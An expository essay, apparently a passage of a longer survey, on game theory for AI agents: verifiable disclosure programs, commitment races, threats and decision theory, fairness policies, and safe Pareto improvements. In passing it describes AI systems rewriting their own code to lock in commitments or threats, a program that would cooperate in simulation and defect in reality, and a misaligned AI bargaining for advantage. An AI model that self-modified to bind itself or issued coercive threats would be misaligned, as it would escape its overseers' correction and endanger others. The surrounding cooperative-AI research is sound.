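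In Myerson and Satterthwaite's model, traders can claim any valuation. DiGiovanni and Clifton instead make types verifiable, while keeping trade voluntary and unsubsidised. Both traders could then submit devices that disclose their valuations to each other and trade at the midpoint whenever the buyer's is higher. The seller who values the good at 0.40 and the buyer who values it at 0.60 would trade at 0.50. *Non-Excludable Bilateral Trade Between Groups* (2023) points out that a suitable price also makes trade efficient if both valuations are public. Conditional devices reveal them only to a trader already bound to the agreed price.

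Changing other assumptions can also make efficient trade possible. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that if the seller's valuation is always 1 or 4 and the buyer's is always 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 is efficient. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) keep valuations private but let the value of money to a trader depend on whether the trader has the object, and find that efficient trade is then sometimes possible. Greater bargaining skill does not solve the problem, because the missed deals result from rational strategies. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) therefore warn that general advances in AI may not solve such problems by default.

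### A program that discloses on condition

The devices in the folk theorem are as brittle as CliqueBot, because they cooperate only with the exact devices that the players agreed on. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore build ε-grounded FairSIRBot (SIR stands for strategic information revelation), a program that responds to what other programs do. It extends ε-grounded FairBot, which avoids endless simulation by sometimes cooperating without checking its opponent.

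Cooperating without checking is harder here because the agreed action depends on everyone's type. A program can't choose that action until the others have disclosed their types, and they may be waiting for it to disclose its own.

The programs share a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1, one for each level of simulation. The submitted programs run at level 1, the programs they simulate run at level 2, and so on. Each program receives the random numbers for its own level and the next, but not the level number itself. With the level number, a program could cooperate in simulations and defect in reality.

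FairSIRBot decides what to disclose as follows:

1. If its own level's number is below ε, it discloses to everyone.
2. Otherwise, it simulates the other programs' disclosures and actions. If they all disclose and act as agreed, it discloses to everyone.
3. If they don't, it discloses only to players that disclose to it and carry out the punishment. If the next level's number is below ε, disclosing to it is enough.

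It chooses its action as follows:

1. If the next level's number is below ε, it runs the others' disclosure rules but stops any that tries to run another program. It plays the agreed action if they all disclose and punishes if they don't.
2. Otherwise, it runs the disclosure rules in full and punishes if anyone withholds information.
3. If everyone discloses and its own level's number is below ε, it plays the agreed action without further checks. If its own number is higher, it also simulates the others' actions, and plays the agreed action only if they all do.

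The simulations end once two consecutive levels both have numbers below ε, which takes 110 levels on average if ε is 0.1 and 10,100 if ε is 0.01. At the first of these two levels, every copy of FairSIRBot discloses immediately, observes that the others do too, and plays the agreed action. The copies at each earlier level observe this cooperation and cooperate as well, so the submitted programs always carry out the agreement. The copies at each level have to share a number because the simulations multiply at every level, and private numbers would almost never all fall below ε together.

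These programs form only an approximate equilibrium. A player that discloses its type but breaks the agreement escapes punishment if either of the first two numbers is below ε, because FairSIRBot then doesn't check its action. This happens with probability 1 − (1 − ε)², or about 2% when ε is 0.01. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that no type can expect to gain more than

δ = ū((1 − ε)⁻² − 1)

by submitting another program that halts whenever the programs it runs halt. Here ū is the highest payoff in the game. If ū is 1, δ is about 0.02 when ε is 0.01 and 0.23 when ε is 0.1, so a smaller error requires longer simulations. FairSIRBot also occasionally punishes a cooperative program, because its shortened check stops any program that needs to run a simulation before it discloses.

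### What the players have to verify

The theorem assumes that players can withhold their types but can't misstate them. Being able to read a player's program doesn't rule out misstatement. If B's program reads the strength of B's army from a file, B can edit the file, so someone still has to inspect the army. Verification may be easier when the private fact is part of the agent itself, such as how much an AI system values an outcome.

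The disclosure must also cover everything the agreement depends on. Otherwise, a weak B might show inspectors its tanks but hide its empty fuel depots, and get the share meant for a strong army.

Finally, if the deal fails, a player must not be able to use what it has learned. Peters and Szentes earlier studied devices that always disclose, but DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that such a device leaves a player open to exploitation while it punishes, so these devices support fewer outcomes. FairSIRBot has a milder form of this problem because it discloses with probability ε whatever the others do. At ε = 0.01, A could reject the settlement and still see B's weak point one time in a hundred.

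A player that reads B's code to check its commitments may also find B's private information there, before any device has decided to disclose it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping this information in a separate module, which is difficult for a neural network without clear internal divisions. Alternatively, AI agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies read each other's full code and report only what the devices decide. If a copy tries to send out anything that a device refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents. The box makes no strategic decisions, so it isn't a mediator, but both sides still have to trust whoever built it.

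If A has seen the weak point, the information cannot be deleted after a successful deal, so A's promise not to attack must remain binding for as long as the weak point exists.

DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the transparency and commitment abilities that their devices require. They also doubted that independently trained networks could understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinated. Hutter had already applied reinforcement learning to programs like ε-grounded FairBot, but building FairSIRBot from neural networks was an open problem. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues still listed implementing such proposals in the real world as future work.

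## Commitment races and how to answer threats and unfair demands

The best response to a program that demands nine of the ten dollars, whatever program it faces, is to accept the remaining dollar. So a player that always makes its best response gives anyone who can predict it a reason to make such demands.

Against opponents who predict it, a player that always demands five dollars does better than one that yields, because the opponents' best response is to demand five too. It does worse only against opponents who demand nine regardless. Suppose a fraction k of opponents do this and the rest predict the player and respond as well as they can. A player that yields gets one dollar from everyone, while a player that insists on five expects 5(1 − k), which is more than 1 if k is below 0.8.

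But insisting on five is also a fixed demand. A player that insisted on nine would expect 9(1 − k) from the same opponents, so the calculation that supports resisting unfair demands also supports making them.

### Decision theories that refuse

Before anyone has demanded nine dollars, a principal can submit a program that refuses to settle for one. An agent is in a harder position when others have predicted its deliberation, because it deliberates after the demand has been made. Causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it will cause, recommends accepting, because refusing can't undo the demand and loses the agent a dollar.

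Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends refusing. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) describes an FDT agent as asking which output of its decision function would lead to the best outcome, instead of which physical action would. This function is the rule that turns the agent's situation into a choice. An opponent who predicts the agent by working out the same function gets the same output, just as two calculators give the same answer to a sum without affecting each other. If the output is "accept one dollar", the opponent demands nine. If it is "refuse", demanding nine would earn the opponent nothing, so the opponent demands five. The agent refuses because that output gets it five dollars instead of one.

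Wei Dai's updateless decision theory reaches the same answer by different reasoning. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it received its current information. In effect, it responds to a demand as it would have committed to respond before hearing it.

The same reasoning applies to threats. In an example from the philosopher Schwarz, Stormy is considering blackmailing Donald over an indiscretion. Suppose Donald loses 1 if he pays and 9 if he is exposed. Stormy threatens him only if she predicts that he will pay, and her predictions are right with probability a. If Donald's policy is to pay, he expects to lose a. If his policy is to refuse, she threatens him only by mistake, and he expects to lose 9(1 − a). Refusing is better if a is above 0.9. At a = 0.99, a refuser loses 0.09 on average and a payer loses 0.99.

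Both theories recommend refusing threats that are made only because the person making them expects them to work. If Stormy would threaten Donald whatever she predicted he would do, a policy of refusal would not prevent the threat, and both theories would recommend paying.

### When the threat arrives anyway

Suppose everyone knows that Donald refuses, and Stormy threatens him anyway. He loses 1 if he pays and 9 if he refuses, and nothing he does now will change her prediction. Under FDT, he should still refuse. Schwarz gives this as one of several cases where, on the standard view in decision theory, people would do better if they were irrational. On that view, Donald has good reason to want to be someone who refuses, but this doesn't make it rational to refuse once he has been threatened. Schwarz thinks FDT gives the wrong answer here and would bet that most people agree.

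MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* presses the objection with a more extreme case. Someone must take one of two boxes, and taking the right-hand box means a small loss. A long-dead predictor, who makes one mistake in a trillion trillion cases, put a bomb in the left-hand box if she predicted that the person would take the right-hand one. The person can see that the bomb is there. FDT still recommends taking the left-hand box and burning to death, because people with that policy almost never find a bomb there, and they avoid the small loss.

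*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* argues that functional decision theory (FDT) is too vague to give real recommendations. This matters for threats because FDT needs a rule for when an opponent's forecast counts as an output of the agent's own function. A forecast based on gossip about the agent probably shouldn't count.

Some defenders reply that the person facing the threat may be a simulation. If Stormy predicts Donald by simulating him in detail, the simulated Donald faces the same threat and can't tell that he is simulated. If he refuses, Stormy doesn't make the real threat, so even a causal decision theorist has a reason to refuse. This reply fails if Stormy predicts Donald by knowing him well rather than by simulating him, or if Donald is certain that he is real. Defenders then have to accept that Donald loses by refusing, and argue that a policy of refusing does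 better on average.

Both camps agree that Donald should bind himself beforehand to refuse, if he can and if Stormy will notice before she decides. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) argues that agents who follow theories like FDT won't necessarily outcompete causal decision theorists, because causal decision theorists can make the same commitments whenever others will observe them. The theories still disagree about agents who never had the chance to commit. But a principal who submits a program for others to read is choosing in advance, so they can submit one that refuses threats without taking a side in that disagreement.

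### The race to commit first

If an agent benefits from committing to refuse threats before one arrives, a threatener likewise benefits from committing to a threat before its target has committed to refusing. Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* describes what can happen when both sides realise this. His argument is about "consequentialists" in a narrow sense, meaning agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions, regardless of whether someone created their options to exploit them.

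Kokotajlo calls such agents both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to yield, and they yield to credible threats unless they have a strong enough reputation to protect. Whoever commits first can therefore dictate terms. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do so at once, they crash.

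Whether an agent commits "first" depends on how much it has learned about the other side's commitments when it makes its own, not on clock time. If it can work out those commitments by thinking about the other agent, thinking longer may put it at a disadvantage, because it will yield to whatever it discovers. Agents are therefore under pressure to commit before they understand the situation.

Suppose two players have ten dollars to divide. Each can wait, or try to bind itself early to demand six. If both wait, they split the money evenly. If only one binds itself, the other yields and takes four. If both try, their commitments cross with probability s, which means that neither learns of the other's in time, and both get nothing. Otherwise, each is equally likely to be first, and they average five. One player's expected payoffs are:

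| | Other binds | Other waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Bind** | 5(1 − s) | 6 |
| **Wait** | 4 | 5 |

Against a player who waits, binding earns $6 instead of $5. Against a player who binds, it earns 5(1 − s) dollars instead of $4, which is better when s is below 0.2. Below that level, binding is better whatever the other player does, so both bind. Each then expects less than the $5 it would have got if both had waited; at s = 0.1, for example, it expects $4.50. The game is then a Prisoner's Dilemma, with binding as defection.

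When s is above 0.2, the game becomes a version of Chicken, where each player wants to bind only if the other waits. In the equilibrium where both players use the same strategy, each binds with probability 1/(5s), and both get nothing with probability 1/(25s). Players bind less often when crossing is more likely, so conflict is most common at s = 0.2, where both players get nothing in one game in five. If simultaneous commitments always cross, this happens in only one game in 25.

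Greedier commitments make the race worse. If bound players demand $9, a player who yields gets only $1, so for any s below 0.8, binding is better whatever the other player does. At s = 0.7, both players still bind, and each expects $1.50.

Commitments designed to prevent bullying can also conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that, long before they meet, each modify themselves to punish bullies. One treats a demand as bullying if it exceeds the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each player the same fraction of the most it could get. When they meet, they end up locked in a war.

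The two standards can conflict in the ten-dollar game if player 2 has no use for more than five dollars. The Nash solution still gives each player five. Player 1 can gain at most ten dollars and player 2 at most five, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them two-thirds of those amounts, $6.67 and $3.33. If player 1 insists on the Kalai–Smorodinsky share and player 2 on the Nash share, their demands add up to $11.67 and both get nothing.

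One objection is that intelligent agents would see this coming. Kokotajlo replies that they would all benefit from learning more before anyone commits, but each benefits individually from committing earlier, so they may commit before they are wise enough to see the danger. Another objection is that costly fights over threats are fairly rare among people. He answers that an AI could bind itself by altering its own code, while people can seldom bind themselves for life just by deciding to. An AI might also find it easier to prove its commitments, and some AIs may be hard to retaliate against. Kokotajlo holds these claims only weakly and is not certain that the problem is big.

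### Accepting with a probability

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped develop FDT, replied to Kokotajlo that commitment races occur only between agents who behave foolishly when they meet someone who seems committed. If he thought five dollars was fair and the other side demanded six, he would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other side would then expect just under 6 × 5/6 = 5 dollars, so it would gain nothing by demanding more than five, however early it had committed. Likewise, he would accept a demand for nine with a probability just under 5/9.

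The responder also loses by this rule, since it expects 4 × 5/6 = $3.33 from a demand for $6, when it could have had $4 by accepting for certain. But refusing outright would leave it with nothing, and under the rule it still accepts most demands that are only slightly unfair.

Suppose that in the race above, any player who learns of the other's commitment in time responds this way. Binding against a player who waits now earns just under $5, so if both players wait, neither has a reason to bind. When both bind and their commitments don't cross, the first to bind expects about $5 and the second about $3.33, an average of $4.17. If the other player binds, each player therefore expects $4.17(1 − s) from binding and $3.33 from waiting, so mutual binding is also an equilibrium when s is below 0.2. Yudkowsky's rule removes the reason to start a race, but a player who believes the other is already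 racing may still do best to join in.

### When the two sides honestly disagree

An honest demand can also exceed what the responder considers fair. Suppose A believes it deserves $6 of the $10, while B thinks an even split is fair. If A proposes its split, B accepts with a probability of about 5/6. A then expects $5 and B $3.33, so together they lose $1.67 on average. If B proposes an even split, it asks for $5 when A thinks B deserves $4, so A accepts with a probability of about 4/5. Each then expects $4, and together they lose $2 on average. The proposer expects only what the other side considers fair, so it gains nothing by exaggerating its demand.

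Yudkowsky suggested a way to lose less in an earlier post, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. He uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Over four rounds, each player gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. Suppose one player will cooperate in only three rounds, and only if the other cooperates in all four. If the other player accepts, it gets 9, which is better than 8, while the first gets 14. But a player that accepts such deals will get no better offers from anyone who can read its code.

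Now suppose the first player honestly believes that it should get 13 and the other 11. Accepting that would also reward players for skewing their ideas of fairness. Yudkowsky proposes accepting a deal in which the first player gets 11 and the other 10. The first player then gets less than the 12 it would get from full cooperation, so it gains nothing from its unusual standard, and both players still do better than 8. In general, he would accept an unfair bargain only if both sides do worse than in the fair one. Each player can list bargains, starting with the one it considers fair and getting steadily worse for both, and they settle on one that both lists allow.

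In the ten-dollar dispute, this could bring A and B close to a split of five for A and four for B. Each would get roughly what the other thinks it deserves, and they would lose only the dollar by which their claims exceed ten. With the two bargaining solutions above, player 1 would get about $5 and player 2 about $3.33, so they would lose $1.67 instead of everything.

Stuart Armstrong proposed that the players go directly to this point, with each receiving exactly what the other considers fair. This wastes less, but a player's claim then doesn't affect its own payoff. If A raised its claim from six dollars to nine, A would still get five, while B would get one instead of four. A spiteful A would lose nothing by doing this, and A could also threaten to do it. Yudkowsky's lists discourage it because A's payoff falls a little whenever A claims more.

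A later post, *Cooperative Oracles*, formalizes the idea by giving each player a "fair set", the outcomes in which that player is assumed not to feel exploited. Neither post settles which outcomes are fair. Yudkowsky assumes a "magical" solution to that problem because different agents' payoffs have no common scale.

### What a fair policy assumes about others

Under what DiGiovanni calls the "Fair Policy", an agent commits to a fair demand and rejects unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness. He argues that this solves the problem only if almost all capable agents adopt it, or if the other side chooses its policy in response. He doubts that either condition holds. An agent with the Fair Policy doesn't let its policy depend on the other side's, to avoid being exploitable. The other side may reason the same way and commit to demanding nine.

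Whether such a demand pays depends on what other agents are like. Suppose a fraction y of them yield to anything and the rest accept a demand for d dollars with probability 5/d. The demand earns

dy + 5(1 − y),

which is more than five if even a few agents yield, and which rises with d. If half of them yield, demanding nine earns seven dollars. The others can compensate by refusing more often, and Yudkowsky noted in the discussion of his post that the penalty has to be steep enough to allow for a few exploitable agents. But if half yield, the rest have to accept a demand for nine less than one time in nine. If more than 5/9 yield, even complete refusal by everyone else isn't enough to deter it.

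A player who thinks most agents yield may therefore demand nine, while one who thinks few do may insist on five. If they meet, they are likely to get nothing, even though each acted sensibly given its beliefs.

Updateless agents face the same difficulty. DiGiovanni points out that if both refuse to let their demands depend on the other's, they are back in a simultaneous game of Chicken. This is the case in the earlier table where s is 1, and binding is the better choice for a player who thinks the probability that the other will bind is below 0.2. If each puts that probability at 0.1, both bind and both get nothing. The two agents may not start from the same prior, meaning the beliefs they held before receiving any information.

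Martín Soto describes this as a general trade-off. An agent that lets its action depend on more information can respond better to its circumstances, but gives others more ways to exploit it. An updateless agent has to use its prior to decide which information may affect its action. According to Soto, no rule for deciding this is right for every prior, so agents with different priors may choose policies that clash, much like agents with different standards of fairness.

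Yudkowsky objects that an updateless agent never needs to avoid learning anything, because it can always react to information as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agrees but says his problem remains, because the agent must still decide in advance which information its action may depend on, and it can get this wrong.

They also disagree about how much intelligence helps. Yudkowsky is suspicious of any argument that perfectly rational agents are bound to waste resources, since many people once believed this about the Prisoner's Dilemma. DiGiovanni replies that the players of a Prisoner's Dilemma can agree on the outcome they want, whereas bargainers want different efficient outcomes. Soto adds that intelligence reliably helps with tasks of fixed difficulty, such as beating a human at Go. He thinks bargaining is more like playing against a copy of oneself, which doesn't get easier to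 beat as one improves. Smarter agents can find better ways to coordinate, but they can also find cleverer ways to get a larger share.

DiGiovanni thinks capable agents are unlikely to all reason in the same way. If they did, an agent could take its own choice of a fair demand as a sign that the others would choose one too. But two agents can follow the same decision theory and still model the situation differently or pay attention to different evidence. They may have learned to bargain against different opponents, and a commitment race may force them to decide before they are very capable.

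Even agents that can read each other's programs may prefer not to. In the later post *Taboo "equilibrium"*, DiGiovanni imagines that Alice has registered her program on a trusted server, where Bob can inspect it before choosing his own and so avoid a clash. But looking suggests that Bob is willing to adapt, so Alice has a reason to make her program demand more if he looks. Suppose it then demands six dollars. Bob can look and take four, or he can demand five without looking. If he thinks there is a probability w that her program demands five when he hasn't looked, and that it otherwise demands more, then demanding five without looking earns him 5w on average. That is better than four if w is above 0.8, but both get nothing if her program does demand more than five.

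Bob could instead submit a program that lowers its demand whenever the two demands clash. But Alice's program could check for this feature and demand more from a program that has it, so Bob may prefer a program without it. DiGiovanni concludes only that agents might fail to coordinate, not that they inevitably will or that risking conflict is always rational.

Lists of steadily worse bargains can also change what players demand. DiGiovanni gives the example of an aligned AI, Friendly, and a misaligned one, Clippy, which is confident that Friendly would back down without a fight. If Clippy agrees to use the lists, Friendly no longer has to fear a damaging conflict and may demand more, so Clippy declines. Friendly could promise not to demand more if Clippy takes part, but to check that promise, Clippy would have to know what Friendly would have demanded otherwise. Safe Pareto improvements are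 a more direct attempt to limit the damage. They are changes to the players' strategies that leave no player worse off, whatever the original strategies were.

The two sides are closer than these exchanges suggest. Kokotajlo agrees with Yudkowsky that agents who deserve to be called rational will probably handle such situations well, but worries that the first AGIs may reason in the narrow, consequentialist way. He suggests these AGIs could avoid thinking in detail about what hostile agents might commit to until they know a good way to bargain. He also expects threats to be less common if agents think many others won't yield. DiGiovanni expects fair demands to be more common than extreme ones, because a wider range of agents will accept them, and he thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict.

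Yudkowsky says he doesn't know how to resolve the underlying problem and was only describing properties that a solution should have. Wei Dai, who has worked on it occasionally since 2009, is unsure that a good solution exists even in theory. Probabilistic refusal is a good answer to an opponent who adjusts to it, but no one in this debate has shown that opponents will adjust.

### When today's deal becomes tomorrow's precedent

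Kokotajlo accepts that reputation restrains bullying when the stakes are low, because even a pure consequentialist will refuse a demand if giving in will invite more. Pei (2025) studies a precise version of this effect in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*.

In Pei's model, two players divide a new prize in every period. Each can stay flexible or incur a small cost c to commit to a share of at least half. Incompatible commitments destroy that period's prize. If only one player commits, it gets the share it demanded and the flexible player gets the rest. If both are flexible, they divide the prize according to a status quo. Pei measures efficiency by the players' total payoff, which is highest under an even split because each additional bit of the prize is worth less to a player than the one before.

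First suppose that the players bargain only once, or that their actions don't affect the status quo. Then no player ever commits to less than the whole prize. Staying flexible does at least as well as committing to one's status quo share or less, and it saves c. So any player who commits will demand more than their status quo share, and any two such commitments clash. A commitment to 60% therefore fails in exactly the same cases as a commitment to 100%, and it earns less when it succeeds.

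For example, let a share x be worth √x, so that half the prize is worth about 0.71 and an even split gives the players 1.41 in total. Suppose the status quo is an even split and c is 0.01. In one kind of equilibrium, one player takes everything and the other gives in, for a total of 0.99. In another, both players randomise, and each stays flexible about 3% of the time and expects a payoff of 0.024. If c were 0.1, each would expect 0.24, so this equilibrium is much worse when commitment is easier.

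Now suppose that each successful division becomes the status quo for the next period. A player that gives in then loses the current prize and also sets a precedent. In the equilibria that Pei constructs, a player whose status quo share has fallen to nothing can expect nothing from then on. Pei proves that if the players are patient enough and c is small enough, in some equilibria both commit to exactly half in almost every period, and their total payoff is close to the maximum.

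Committing to half protects a player because a rival who demands everything then clashes with that commitment, which leaves the status quo unchanged. If both players always committed to half, either could save c by staying flexible, but the other would then have a reason to demand everything. In equilibrium, each player therefore occasionally stays flexible and occasionally demands everything, though very rarely when c is small and the players are patient. The equilibrium also doesn't depend on threats to waste large parts of future prizes, which the players would later want to renegotiate.

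Pei's theorem shows that such equilibria exist, but it doesn't show that players will reach them, and the same model also has very wasteful equilibria. The contrast with a single round also depends on how players value their shares. If every dollar is worth the same, as in the ten-dollar game, one player can take everything without reducing the total by more than the cost of its commitment. A precedent can restrain only players who expect to bargain again, so it offers little protection when everything depends on a single deal.

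## Renegotiation and safe Pareto improvements

The standards of fairness in the last section help only if the other side shares them or adjusts to them. Another approach leaves each side's demands unchanged and changes only what happens when those demands clash. Two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory could draw lots for it, giving each the same chance of getting the territory as it would have of winning the war. They would avoid the damage of a war without having to agree on a fair division, though they would still have to agree to the draw.

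A Pareto improvement is safe if it holds whatever the players' original strategies were. To recognise an ordinary Pareto improvement, the players have to know what would have happened otherwise, and bargainers often disagree about that. For example, if each driver in a game of Chicken expects the other to swerve, neither will agree to toss a coin to decide who swerves.

### Delegates who play a less harmful game

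Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduced the concept with a story about two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that discover oil in the desert between them. Each decides whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. If only one has an army, it gets 5 and the other gets −5. An army is therefore better whatever the other country does, and both raise one. The remaining payoffs, with Aliceland's first, are:

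| | Both have armies | Neither has an army |
|---|---|---|
| **Both demand the desert** | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| **Only Aliceland demands it** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Only Bobbesia demands it** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Neither demands it** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission, because it trusts the commission's judgment more than its own. It can't predict what the commissions will do, but it can still do better than telling its commission to play the game as it stands. It orders the commission not to raise an army, and to treat a clash of demands as if it were still worth −3. The order applies only if the other parliament gives the same one, since otherwise an unarmed country could face an armed one.

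Two assumptions show that neither country can lose by this:

- The commissions never choose a strictly dominated action, meaning one that some other action beats whatever the other side does. Removing such actions from a game doesn't change how they play it.
- The commissions play isomorphic games in the same way. Two games are isomorphic if renaming the actions and rescaling each player's payoffs turns one into the other.

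The first assumption removes the unarmed actions from the original game, leaving only the column with two armies. The game that the parliaments order their commissions to play has the same payoffs, but its actions have different names. By the second assumption, the commissions therefore reach the unarmed counterpart of whatever outcome they would have reached with armies. Three of the four outcomes are worth the same as before, and the fourth improves from −3 to 1 for both countries.

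In general, write Π(Γ) for the outcome that the delegates would reach in a game Γ. A modified game Γ′ is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if, for every player i,

uᵢ(Π(Γ′)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(Γ)) with certainty.

The parliaments can apply this definition without knowing any probabilities. If each commission demanded the desert a quarter of the time, for example, the countries would fight one time in sixteen, and the orders would raise each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1.

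The commissions have to treat a clash as worse than it is. If they used the countries' real payoffs in the unarmed game, each would do better to demand the desert whatever the other did, and both countries would always get 1. A country that could have had 2 because its rival would have yielded would then reject the change. The artificial −3 preserves each country's bargaining strength.

Instructions that improve on the default ones aren't necessarily the best available. A parliament might do better with a third instruction, such as an order to demand the desert whatever happens, and the definition of a safe Pareto improvement gives it no reason not to try. The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses this objection in its 2026 research agenda and credits it to Oesterheld.

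### Surrogate goals and simulated wars

A surrogate goal is an added goal that is meant to draw threats away from what its owner cares about. The idea comes from a 2017 post by Baumann. Suppose B threatens to destroy A's factory unless A pays 3, and A's delegate pays with probability 0.7. If it refuses, B carries out the threat, which costs A 10 and B 1. Now A makes its delegate care just as much about a certain flag, which is worthless to A. B can burn the flag at a cost of 0.9, and the delegate is as likely to pay to save the flag as to save the factory. The expected payoffs are:

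| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **B threatens the factory** | −5.1 | 1.80 |
| **B threatens the flag** | −2.1 | 1.83 |

B prefers to threaten the flag because the threat works just as well and B loses less by carrying it out. A still pays as often as before, but loses nothing when its delegate refuses.

The delegate has to respond almost equally to threats against the flag and threats against the factory. If it gave in much less readily to threats against the flag, B would threaten the factory instead. If it gave in much more readily, B would have a reason to demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls the right balance concession equivalence and points out that a delegate can achieve it without a broad change to its preferences, just by adopting a policy of responding to the substitute threat as it would to the real one. If B doubts that the delegate will follow this policy, A can make the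 substitute threat slightly more effective to compensate B for the risk.

In a simulated war, the players bargain as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they accept the result of a simulation or a lottery instead of fighting. Single combat between champions is a historical precedent.

In the earlier example, A demands 0.90 of a prize, would win a war with probability 0.6, and is equally likely to face a B with a high or a low cost of fighting. Only a low-cost B fights. If A and the low-cost B draw lots instead of fighting, A's expected payoff before it knows B's type rises from 0.70 to 0.75.

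This calculation assumes that a high-cost B still accepts A's demand. But B would get 0.4 from refusing under the lottery, compared with 0.1 under a real war, so it now has a reason to refuse. If it refused, A could get no more than 0.6 from either type, which is less than it expected when refusal led to a real war. A should therefore agree to the lottery only if B will concede whenever it would have conceded to avoid a real war. If B's cost is private, A may not be able to check this just by reading B's program.

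### Programs that are optimal and still clash

The parliaments had no probabilistic beliefs about their commissions. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study players who do have such beliefs and who submit programs that can read each other. They use a solution concept called subjective equilibrium. Let βᵢ be player i's beliefs about the other player's program. A pair of programs, together with the players' beliefs, is a subjective equilibrium if each player's program pᵢ maximises

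E[ Uᵢ(pᵢ, pⱼ) ], where pⱼ is drawn from βᵢ.

Each program only has to be a best response to its player's expectations, which, unlike in a Nash equilibrium, may be wrong.

Their example is the Scheduling Game, in which two people have AI assistants arrange a meeting. They meet only if both assistants choose the same slot out of three, and otherwise both get nothing. Meeting in Slot 1 is worth 3 to player 1 and 1 to player 2. Slot 2 reverses these payoffs, and Slot 3 is worth 1 to each.

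Player 1 thinks that player 2 may have submitted a program that chooses Slot 1 if it reads exactly "always Slot 1", and Slot 2 otherwise. Player 2 might want this program because it gives up player 2's favourite slot only against an opponent that will never move. Suppose player 1 assigns it probability w, and "always Slot 2" probability 1 − w. Submitting "always Slot 1" then earns player 1 an expected 3w, and the best alternative earns 1, so player 1 submits "always Slot 1" if w is above ⅓. If player 2 has the mirror-image beliefs, player 2 submits "always Slot 2". The players then fail to meet and both get nothing, although each program was the best choice given its owner's beliefs.

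### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues add a second stage. Each player takes the program it would have submitted anyway, called its default, and places it inside a renegotiation program. It also chooses a renegotiation function, which assigns to each outcome either the same outcome or a Pareto improvement on it. The program then works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If not, it runs its default against the other program and stops.
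2. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. It applies both players' renegotiation functions to that outcome.
4. If both functions give the same result, it plays its part of that result. If they differ, it plays its part of the default outcome.

In the Scheduling Game, both renegotiation functions might choose Slot 3 whenever the players' defaults would fail to produce a meeting. "Always Slot 1" and "always Slot 2" still clash, but the programs detect this before they act and choose Slot 3, so each player gets 1 instead of nothing. If the defaults had agreed on Slot 1 or Slot 2, the programs would have kept that slot. Giving both players the same function is therefore a safe Pareto improvement, whatever defaults they start from.

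It is less obvious that each player would choose to take part. Suppose player 1 replaces an ordinary program with a renegotiation program that has the old one as its default. If player 2's program doesn't renegotiate, or proposes a different improvement, player 1 gets the same result as before. If player 2's program proposes the same improvement, player 1 does at least as well, so switching never leaves player 1 worse off. DiGiovanni and colleagues conclude that players always prefer some renegotiation program, but this also requires that a player who expects to do equally well either way chooses to renegotiate.

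### A guarantee for players who want different improvements

Player 1 prefers to turn a clash into Slot 1, and player 2 prefers Slot 2. If each writes its preferred slot into its renegotiation function, the functions differ and both players get nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem. The players have the same dispute as before, but now over how to renegotiate.

DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of it by letting each program announce a set of acceptable improvements instead of a single one. If the two sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome that is efficient among those in the overlap. If they don't, the defaults apply. The players don't need to bargain over the rule, because either of them could get the same result under another rule by changing its set.

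The guarantee is a pair of payoffs called the Pareto meet minimum. For each player, it is the lowest payoff that the player gets in any efficient outcome:

mᵢ = min of uᵢ(a) over all efficient outcomes a.

In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes are Slot 1, Slot 2 and lotteries between them. Each player's lowest payoff among these outcomes is 1, so the Pareto meet minimum is 1 for each player.

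Suppose the programs would otherwise give each player 0. Player 1 can add to its set every outcome that gives player 2 exactly 1 and player 1 anything from 1 to 3. Player 2 can add every outcome that gives player 1 exactly 1 and player 2 anything from 1 to 3. The two additions overlap only where each player gets 1, so the players agree on that outcome without having chosen it together.

The additions are cautious because player 1 offers player 2 nothing above the minimum. If player 1 also offered outcomes worth 2 to player 2, player 2 could remove Slot 1 from its own set and hold out for those outcomes. Each set must also depend on what the other program would accept. If player 1's program always added the point that gives each player a payoff of 1, the selection rule might pick that point over an outcome that player 1 prefers and player 2 would also have accepted. One such outcome is a 50%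 chance of meeting in Slot 1, which is worth 1.5 to player 1 and 0.5 to player 2.

The theorem states that if a subjective equilibrium leaves some player below its minimum, extending both players' sets in this way gives another subjective equilibrium in which neither player gets less than its minimum. It assumes that each player is certain the other won't respond to the extension, except by adding more of the same outcomes to its own set. The selection rule must also never make anyone worse off when the only new outcomes in the overlap are improvements for both.

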